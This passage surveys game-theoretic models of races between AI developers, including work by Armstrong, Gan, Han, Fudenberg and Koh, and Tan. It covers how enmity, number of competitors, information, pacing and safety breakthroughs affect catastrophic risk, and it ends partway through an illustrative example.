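Enmity raises the risk in every column, because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Adding teams also raises the risk here, mainly because it narrows the gap in capability between the best two. That gap averages μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so it is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take chances in that case and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

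Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own. A team in that position that cuts its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. The cut also adds *x* to the risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). Once teams can see one another, a leader and its close rival both know that a small cut will decide the race.

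Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the parameters. In the table, full information is safer when enmity is 0.5. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is higher with full information (42%) than when each team knows only its own capability (33%).

Armstrong and colleagues' comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include luck, so a lead improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Information then has two opposite effects, because states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is riskier than private information only when small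 leads are very likely to decide the race. They also relax the assumption that the loser's precautions don't matter. The more those precautions affect the outcome, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good that each state can leave to the other.

#### Ways to lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, or having them share technologies and discoveries. In their model, however, sharing discoveries can reduce safety. If the leader in the example shares a discovery that raises the runner-up's capability by 0.1, its lead halves and its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Enmity would then have to halve to restore the original safety level. The same problem arises with any safety method that also raises capability substantially.

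Bova and colleagues study windfall clauses, which make losing less bad without narrowing the lead. Under such a clause, companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose the two teams in the example pledge half the prize, and each thinks that seeing this half go to those causes is only 20% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Even after the donation, both teams can expect more than before, at 0.65 for the leader and 0.47 for the runner-up. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. Their analysis assumes that everyone believes the winner will pay, but a company with that much money and power might find a way to avoid paying.

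### A fixed budget for speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, a team gives up speed to be safe, but its resources have no fixed limit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

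A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. Suppose also that the winner's chance of avoiding doom equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on safety, and that a firm values only a safe win. With two equal firms, a firm that spends 10% more on speed raises its chance of winning by only about 5%, because it also raises the industry's total spending on speed by 5%. With five firms, the total rises by only 2%, so the firm's chance rises by about 8%. Safety falls by the same amount in both cases. In equilibrium, with the industry's total budget held fixed, two firms each put a third of their budgets into speed, three firms put in 40%, and five put in 44%.

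Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which the firms spend so little on safety that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, yet they race anyway. Below that size, the expected value is positive. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

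With the invented payoffs, a side whose rival was racing at a 20% risk also lost less by racing than by not racing, but that risk was assumed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the firms create the risk, and adding firms is enough to turn a race worth winning into one that every firm would be better off without.

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the same critical market size. Below that size, the extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, while above it they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. They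 also give a reason to take companies' requests for regulation seriously, since a firm stuck in a race with negative value gains from a rule that slows everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that players race even when racing has negative value, but it uses a model of when to deploy a risky technology. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when they deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore does not deter anyone.

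This cancellation works only if the danger is the same whoever wins. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up can overtake the leader only with a less safe system, so the danger restrains it. Which description is better depends on whether a developer's speeding up mostly changes who builds the technology or how dangerous it is. If it changes only who builds it, warnings about the size of the disaster will not slow the race, though the basic argument for sharing still applies.

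### The prize and other people's danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI labs to study how much competition speeds them up. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and chooses the share for capability research only once. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so the labs choose their speed but not their safety effort.

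At each moment a lab's system carries a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [danger of the current system + danger per step × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore lets a lab reach each stage knowing more about safety, but it also keeps the lab at each stage longer, exposed to the remaining danger. If safety research added no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

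A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future of all three. If they survive, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving first raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, from a third if all three arrive together to 55% if it arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together.

#### Why each lab goes too fast

If all three labs arrive a month earlier, the group gains only by getting the money sooner, which Gan values at 0.25% a month, because one of them wins the prize in any case. A single lab that arrives a month earlier gets the same 0.25% and also takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5%. Gan calls the pursuit of this extra gain the contest.

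The lab also ignores part of the danger. When it speeds up, the additional hazard threatens three businesses and the prize, but the lab counts only the threat to its own prospects, a third of the total. This is the hazard externality. A lab gaining 2.75% from a month's haste, and counting a third of the harm, will slow down only if a month of delay removes at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. It is not quite the same as the probability of catastrophe.) A rule that binds all three labs and maximises their joint value would require only 0.25 points. The results are:

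| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

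The figures in the first row are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50%. The model's result is the difference between that row and the others. Much of the difference depends on Gan's assumption that each lab's computing power doubles every six months, however slowly its AI improves. Computing power therefore grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so labs that spend 0.06% of it on capability research still finish. A real company whose products barely improved for years might struggle to pay for such growth. The row with a 12-month limit is probably closer to anything a government would try, and the risk in that row is still 47%.

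The contest and the hazard externality raise the risk far more together than separately, because each lab counts only a third of the danger from its own research, which triples the effect of every reason to hurry. Without the contest, the risk falls to 12%. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%. Gan attributes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest if he removes it first and 39% if he removes it second, an average of 65%. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44% and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap.

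The model is less useful to someone who thinks the danger is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs won't choose the 50% share however strong or weak the contest is, because the wish to be paid sooner and the hazard externality already push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that estimates for a full-speed race should be higher than those that also cover gentler futures.

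#### One lab slows down

If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 5%, the risk falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three labs made the same cut.

UChicago Harris reports that when one company convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, but Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. After a small act of restraint, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of the business and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize worth three times *B*. This is exactly Gan's baseline, so a small act of restraint by one lab has almost no effect on the others there, though larger ones do slow them down.

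#### Publishing everything, or only safety

Gan finds that competition would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately, even though publication usually helps rivals go faster. In the model, immediate publication gives all the labs the same capability at all times, so no lab can get ahead. A lab that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion. It therefore makes the same trade-off that the common rule would make for the group, instead of gaining the whole benefit of haste while counting a third of the harm.

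In Armstrong's model, sharing a single discovery is dangerous because it brings the runner-up closer while both teams can still get ahead by cutting safety, so the race becomes tighter. Complete publication is safe here because it removes the possibility of getting ahead. Partial publication could have either effect. Gan notes that real releases fall short of complete publication because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them. A lab could also regain an advantage by secretly holding something back, so the arrangement does not enforce itself.

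If labs published only their safety findings, their capabilities would stay separate, so the contest and the hazard externality would remain. Gan does not model this directly, but he does test the effect of making safety research more productive at every lab, as pooled findings should. A 25% increase in productivity lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs don't change their speed. But with less danger left to remove, each month of delay is worth less to them, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends at 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, the labs' faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

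This is risk compensation, but it offsets only part of the gain, and what remains is large. If pooling doubled what each lab learned about safety in a month, the risk would be 44% even after the labs had sped up, compared with 57% when one lab almost stops its capability research. Gan does not work out whether a lab would gain by sharing its findings unilaterally, knowing that its rivals would then go faster.

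#### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accept safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster. Audits can still lower the risk if they make labs do more for safety. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to about 4%.

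A fall from 75% to 54% is still a substantial improvement, though the accord does not require a fivefold increase in safety work. The model is also a poor guide to whether labs would make that increase on their own. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so a lab free to choose its safety share would move the computing power it uses to serve them into safety and lose nothing. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share. A real company would lose revenue by moving that computing power, and the model leaves this out.

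### Agreement, and who holds the safety knowledge

In these models, developers can fully understand and fear the danger and still take more risk than they would if they decided together, because a developer keeps the benefits of getting ahead while its rivals bear part of the danger. More competitors usually make this worse, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own strength. A rule that binds every developer works better than restraint by one developer alone.

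The models differ on the effect of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead allows the front-runner to be careful. In Gan's model, the hope of a lead drives the race, and removing that hope slows it. Both could be right about different stages of a race, since the prospect of a large lead makes everyone hurry beforehand, and a developer that gains one can then be careful.

Nearly all of these models treat safety as private. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its own safety level, and nothing it learns helps another. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm pays for safety from its own budget. Gan's labs each build up their own safety knowledge, which is shared only when they publish their capability research and work from a single frontier. Emery-Xu and colleagues start with private safety levels and consider sharing as an extension. Fudenberg and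 Koh instead assume a single safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate for both firms, so every advance in safety is shared from the start, and neither firm can speed it up by paying for it.

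## Models in which the race unfolds over time

A developer that sets its safety level once can only guess what its rivals will do. In a longer race, it can watch them and respond, cutting corners after a rival does or slowing down after a rival slows. This gives each developer a reason to avoid shortcuts, since taking one may make its competitor less cautious too. But the threat of a response deters shortcuts only if enough of the race remains for the response to hurt.

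### A race in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race that takes *W* rounds of careful work. In each round, two developers sell what they have built so far, and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs *c*. UNSAFE costs nothing and multiplies the developer's speed by *s*, which is greater than 1. The two divide the round's income, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give the simplest version of the payoffs for one round:

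| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

The 2019 version adds a probability, *p*_fo, that someone finds out about the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing that round.

The first developer to finish also wins a large prize, *B*, which the two split if they finish together. A developer that always plays UNSAFE needs only *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p*_r a setback wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays UNSAFE half the time, it runs half that risk.

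The length of the race strongly affects the payoffs. The next table shows a developer's average payoff per round over the whole race, using values from the 2019 paper (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000), a 60% risk of a setback and no chance of detection. A "copier" plays SAFE in the first round and then repeats its rival's previous move, which game theorists call reciprocity.

| | Prize after 100 rounds | Prize after a million rounds |
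|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 1.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 61 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe against a copier | 61 | 0.81 |

When the prize is near, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Being unsafe earns a developer 61 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 31 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Copying the rival's behavior is almost useless as a deterrent, because the rival is already half a round's work ahead by the time the copier sees the first shortcut. Matching the rival's speed from then on doesn't close the gap, so the rival still takes the whole prize.

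When the prize is a million rounds away, it adds only about 0.01 to the value of each round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on current income. The race then becomes a stag hunt, and copying the rival deters it from playing unsafe. The copier loses a little in the first round but allows its rival no further advantage, so an unsafe rival earns 0.81 instead of the 1.0 it would earn by staying safe.

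#### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues use a method from evolutionary biology, in which successful behaviour becomes more common, rather than assuming that developers calculate their best strategy. In a population of 100 developers, each sometimes compares its earnings with another's and may adopt the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)). If β is zero, developers ignore earnings and switch half the time, and if β is large, they nearly always copy the better earner. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Over a long period, the strategy that earns more against an even mix of itself and its competitor tends to prevail.

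This rule gives a simple condition when the prize is near enough for current income to be negligible. Per round, a safe developer earns *B*/2*W* against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*_r)*sB*/*W* against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one. Safety spreads only if *p*_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), but two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones once *p*_r exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 78% and 33%. Between them, the population ends up unsafe although everyone would earn more if all were safe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips safety precautions and wins.

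Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only between the two thresholds, and that below the lower one, 33%, it would hold back worthwhile risk-taking. That advice depends heavily on the model's definition of harm, in which a developer that suffers a setback loses only its winnings and harm to people outside the race is left out. If a disaster were much worse than losing those winnings, the lower threshold would be far below 33%.

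When the prize is distant, with the same values and no detection, developers that are always safe prevail over unsafe ones only if the risk is above 64%. Han and colleagues' formula gives copiers a threshold of 25%, but it leaves out the risk they run when they play unsafe rounds in reply. Including that risk raises their threshold to 50%, which is still well below 64%.

The supplement to the paper also considers a setback that wipes out both developers' earnings, whichever one caused it. This is closer to the kind of disaster that the argument for sharing depends on. It makes safety harder to sustain in a long race, where the threshold for developers that are always safe rises from 64% to 74% because caution no longer protects them from a rival's mistakes. In a short race, the change makes no difference, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left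 to wipe out.

Applying these models to advanced AI requires care, because learning by imitation takes many races, with survivors who can see which strategies worked, and a race to build superintelligence might happen only once. The copier's behaviour is realistic enough, though. In a laboratory version of the race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more inclined to be unsafe.

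#### Rewards, punishments and unequal developers

Because copying fails when the prize is near, Han and colleagues give safe developers stronger responses. One type of developer punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, but loses some of its own speed in doing so. Another type rewards a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by exchanging knowledge or staff, and also loses some speed. If the prize is large and punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, safety prevails wherever it is better for everyone. Unlike rewards, punishment can also suppress worthwhile risk-taking.

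The reward is a kind of sharing, but unlike giving away a safety method, it makes the rival faster rather than safer. It also goes only to a rival that is already behaving well, though by the argument for sharing, a careless rival needs the safety method most.

Developers also differ in how many others they compete with. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks. Unsafe behaviour becomes less common in both short and long races when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, but changes little when every developer has the same number. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could concentrate on a well-connected minority. The result may be less useful at the frontier of AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

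### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Han and colleagues' model, a safe round does not make the next round safer. Safety knowledge does accumulate in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, whose paper appeared in September 2026, soon after the heads of several American AI companies had called for pacing. In their model, each of two firms sets its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. The threshold represents whatever makes advanced systems safe to have, such as alignment research or institutional preparedness.

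There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate depends on how far that firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and typically grows with that distance. If development pauses above the threshold, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

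#### Racing and pacing

A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where the two firms stand. If they are level and exactly on the threshold, both move at speed *g* and stay safe indefinitely. If they are level but below the threshold, they race up to it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

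Under this strategy, the firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader chooses how far to go before it pauses and lets its rival catch up.

Whether either strategy can be an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The table gives their two cutoffs and the values for one of their worked examples, in which α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

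| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better racing than pacing, and a firm on the threshold can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so a leader will slow down without any promise from its rival.

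Between the cutoffs the firms are in a kind of stag hunt. In the example, where the effective hazard is 0.9, two level firms on the threshold each expect discounted profits of 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, per unit of their current profit rate. Both prefer pacing, but a leader cannot bring it about by slowing down alone. If its rival is committed to racing, a leader with a small advantage expects 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

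If firms can also base their choices on what has happened before, they can sustain pacing with the threat that both will race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms value it at least as much as mutual racing.

#### Faster safety progress

When the threshold rises faster, racing becomes less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. But racing also becomes less rewarding, because a firm that keeps to the threshold can go faster. In this model the second effect is at least as strong, so faster safety progress favours pacing. For example, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.4, and racing stops being an equilibrium.

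This does not work for every kind of risk. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, a racing firm runs very little risk when *g* is close to 1, because it barely leaves the threshold. With the profit figures from the example, racing remains an equilibrium at *g* = 1/2 if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls only to 4 as *g* approaches 1. Two firms that expect each other to race can therefore keep racing however quickly safety improves, even though both might prefer to pace.

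#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

Pacing can survive a short enough lag. With the profit figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time, during which a racing firm's own progress would more than triple its profit. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09 units, during which that progress would raise profit by about a fifth. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal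 progress, perhaps through evaluators inside the company.

Transparency has a more complicated effect when firms doubt each other's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop at a fixed speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither continues past the point where the growth in profit from developing while the rival stands still no longer exceeds the hazard.

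If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time. Faster detection can create a different problem when each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem, so a partial improvement in monitoring can be worse than either little monitoring or a lot.

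### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, first posted December 2025) examines the end of a race, when either of two players could deploy artificial general intelligence. The probability that the system is safe rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting is therefore safer, but whoever deploys first takes most or all of the prize.

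With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning and −50 for disaster, this can lead to premature deployment. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and the loser gets nothing. A player that deploys now can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3. If its rival deploys instead, it can expect −10, so it deploys despite the expected loss. If both had waited until the chance of safety was 95%, the first to deploy could have expected 6 and the other −2.5, so both would have been better off, whichever deployed first.

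Doubling the loss from disaster changes the −3 to −13 and the −10 to −20, leaving the gap at 7. Because the added loss cancels out, a larger disaster deters no one. In the example, a player would rather go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 13.75. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this range because it raises only the second figure.

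Tan proposes two remedies. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as someone deciding for both sides, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from disaster, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 48%, which would make coming second nearly as good as coming first.

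#### The trap for the safer developer

The cancellation disappears if a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, but the result is even more haste. Going first now has an additional attraction, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

**loss from disaster × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)**

When a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, greater fear of disaster gives it more reason to deploy first. Suppose it gives its own system a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance. The premium is 50 × 0.15 = 7.5. The player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose 3.5 by deploying and 10 by letting its rival go first.

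If the belief is correct, deploying first reduces the danger compared with letting the rival deploy at the same moment. But both players can hold this belief about themselves, and both then rush to deploy systems that would have been safer with more time. Overconfidence also made a stag hunt look like a prisoner's dilemma in the payoff comparisons, but here it makes fear of disaster a reason to race.

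Tan does not model sharing a safety method, but the formula suggests a strong reason to do it. If the player could raise its rival's chance of safety to 95%, and believed that it had succeeded, the premium would fall to zero. The player would still want to win the prize. Sharing would remove only the reason to race that each side bases on the other's carelessness, which in this example accounts for nearly half of the advantage of going first.

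### Leaders and frustrated laggards

Tan's players can deploy equally capable systems, whereas the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) can differ in what they know. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of advancing in each period. It can deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, except at the highest level of knowledge, where the technology is completely safe. A state receives 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* measures enmity. Both receive −1 if there is a disaster.

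A laggard at the lowest level has only one version to deploy, which it barely understands. If it catches up to the middle level, it can get the same performance from a version with a margin of safety. In one of the paper's examples, the risk that a single deployment causes a disaster then falls from 11% to 1%. Whether catching up makes the race safer therefore depends on what the laggard would have done while behind.

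When enmity is low, both states wait for the safe technology and there is no risk. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back while it is behind. Once it catches up, both states deploy the more cautious version, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles on its poorly understood technology, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

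This conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which two equally capable teams with any enmity abandon safety altogether, because the smallest cut in safety decides the race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge makes a given level of performance safer, so a state that catches up has less need to take risks. Sharing a discovery that closes the gap is therefore dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it may lead a hostile and capable laggard to take fewer risks.

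Stafford and colleagues warn that this is not a general argument for helping laggards. Helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up could also lower the risk. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the risk. A leader might instead use its knowledge to bargain for restraint, as in the pacts that *The IAEA Solution* describes.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ most sharply on whether greater danger slows the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out the racing strategy, while in Tan's model the size of the disaster makes no difference when rivals are equally safe. The models make different assumptions about what happens when one developer holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard immediately, because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. In Tan's, a player that holds back leaves the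 decision to its rival, which deploys a system with the same risk. Tan similarly notes that RAND's prisoner's dilemma model covers the choice to start racing, whereas his own players are already in the race.

Both descriptions could fit the same race at different times. While the leader is well ahead and no one has a decisive system, the danger depends largely on the leader's own speed, so slowing down makes the race safer. In the last weeks before two rivals could both deploy, slowing down may add very little safety. If so, an agreement to slow down is much more likely to work early in the race than late.

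Fudenberg and Koh's model also has no finish line. The leading firm earns more than its rival, but both keep earning until a disaster occurs, so there is always time to punish a firm that speeds up. In Han and colleagues' short race, a large prize close at hand weakens the threat of punishment. Adding a decisive prize to Fudenberg and Koh's model would probably make pacing harder to sustain, especially if firms could hide their progress until they were about to win.

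The models differ in a similar way on monitoring. In the September model, revealing progress sooner always makes pacing easier. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from the end, but to make a laggard sprint once it learns that its rival is about to deploy. At that point the laggard gains nothing by waiting, because the winner takes everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize.

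None of these models lets a developer decide how much safety knowledge to produce or whom to give it to. Safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model comes from outside the firms, so their result that faster progress favours pacing does not show that a firm would gain by paying for research. In Tan's model, safety improves over time at a rate the players cannot change, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge arrives by chance. Tan reports preliminary work in which players choose their safety investment. This work suggests that unequal investment can create the saviour premium, which gives the developer that has spent more on safety an added reason to rush.

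Because the threshold is fixed, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also develop at some positive speed without any risk, which Gan's labs cannot do. Better safety research therefore lets these firms give up less when they hold back, whereas Gan's labs respond to it partly by speeding up.

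## Why cheaper safety does not always mean less risk

In Gan's model, labs lose about 30% of a safety gain by speeding up. In other models, developers lose all of it or end up in more danger than before.

### Spending a breakthrough on performance

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act as their builders intend, and explain it to every company and government that needs it, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, uses this puzzle to introduce the safety-performance tradeoff model.

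The model starts with a curve that shows the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. More performance means less safety, so a developer chooses the two together. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a developer that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But it could instead build a system that performs better and is as dangerous as the old one. Rivals have a strong reason to do this, and Modeling Cooperation finds that competition can erode the entire safety benefit.

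The result changes at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary won't use a safety breakthrough to increase performance, so the breakthrough makes its system safer. If safety keeps getting cheaper, total risk may stay the same for a while and start to fall only when companies reach the boundary.

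Companies that care little about safety are probably already as reckless as they can be, whereas a somewhat careful developer may respond to a small safety improvement by becoming more reckless. Safety improvements may therefore help most when careless developers adopt them. This favours sharing with a careless rival, provided the rival uses the method.

A breakthrough can even raise total risk in this model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough makes researchers more likely to push the boundary outwards. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, but less than when companies are far from the boundary.

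### An illustration: risk that stays at one third

The following contest is an illustration with invented numbers. Two firms each choose a level of performance, *x*. Firm *i* wins with probability *x*_i/(*x*_i + *x*_j), and if it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − *kx*_i. Here *k* is the danger that each unit of performance adds, so safety research lowers *k*. A safe win is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Firm *i* can therefore expect:

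*x*_i(1 − *kx*_i)/(*x*_i + *x*_j)

Suppose the firms are level and one of them raises its performance by 1%. Its chance of winning grows by about 0.5% of its former value, from 50% to 50.25%, because the firm has also raised the total. Its chance of avoiding disaster shrinks by about *kx*/(1 − *kx*) percent. The firm gains by going further until the two effects balance:

*kx*/(1 − *kx*) = 1/2, which gives *kx* = 1/3

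If research makes each unit of performance half as dangerous, both firms double their performance. The winner's risk of causing a disaster, *kx*, therefore stays at one third, whatever the value of *k*. Neither firm gains from the research, since each still has an expected payoff of 1/3.

Now suppose that no firm can raise its performance above 10.

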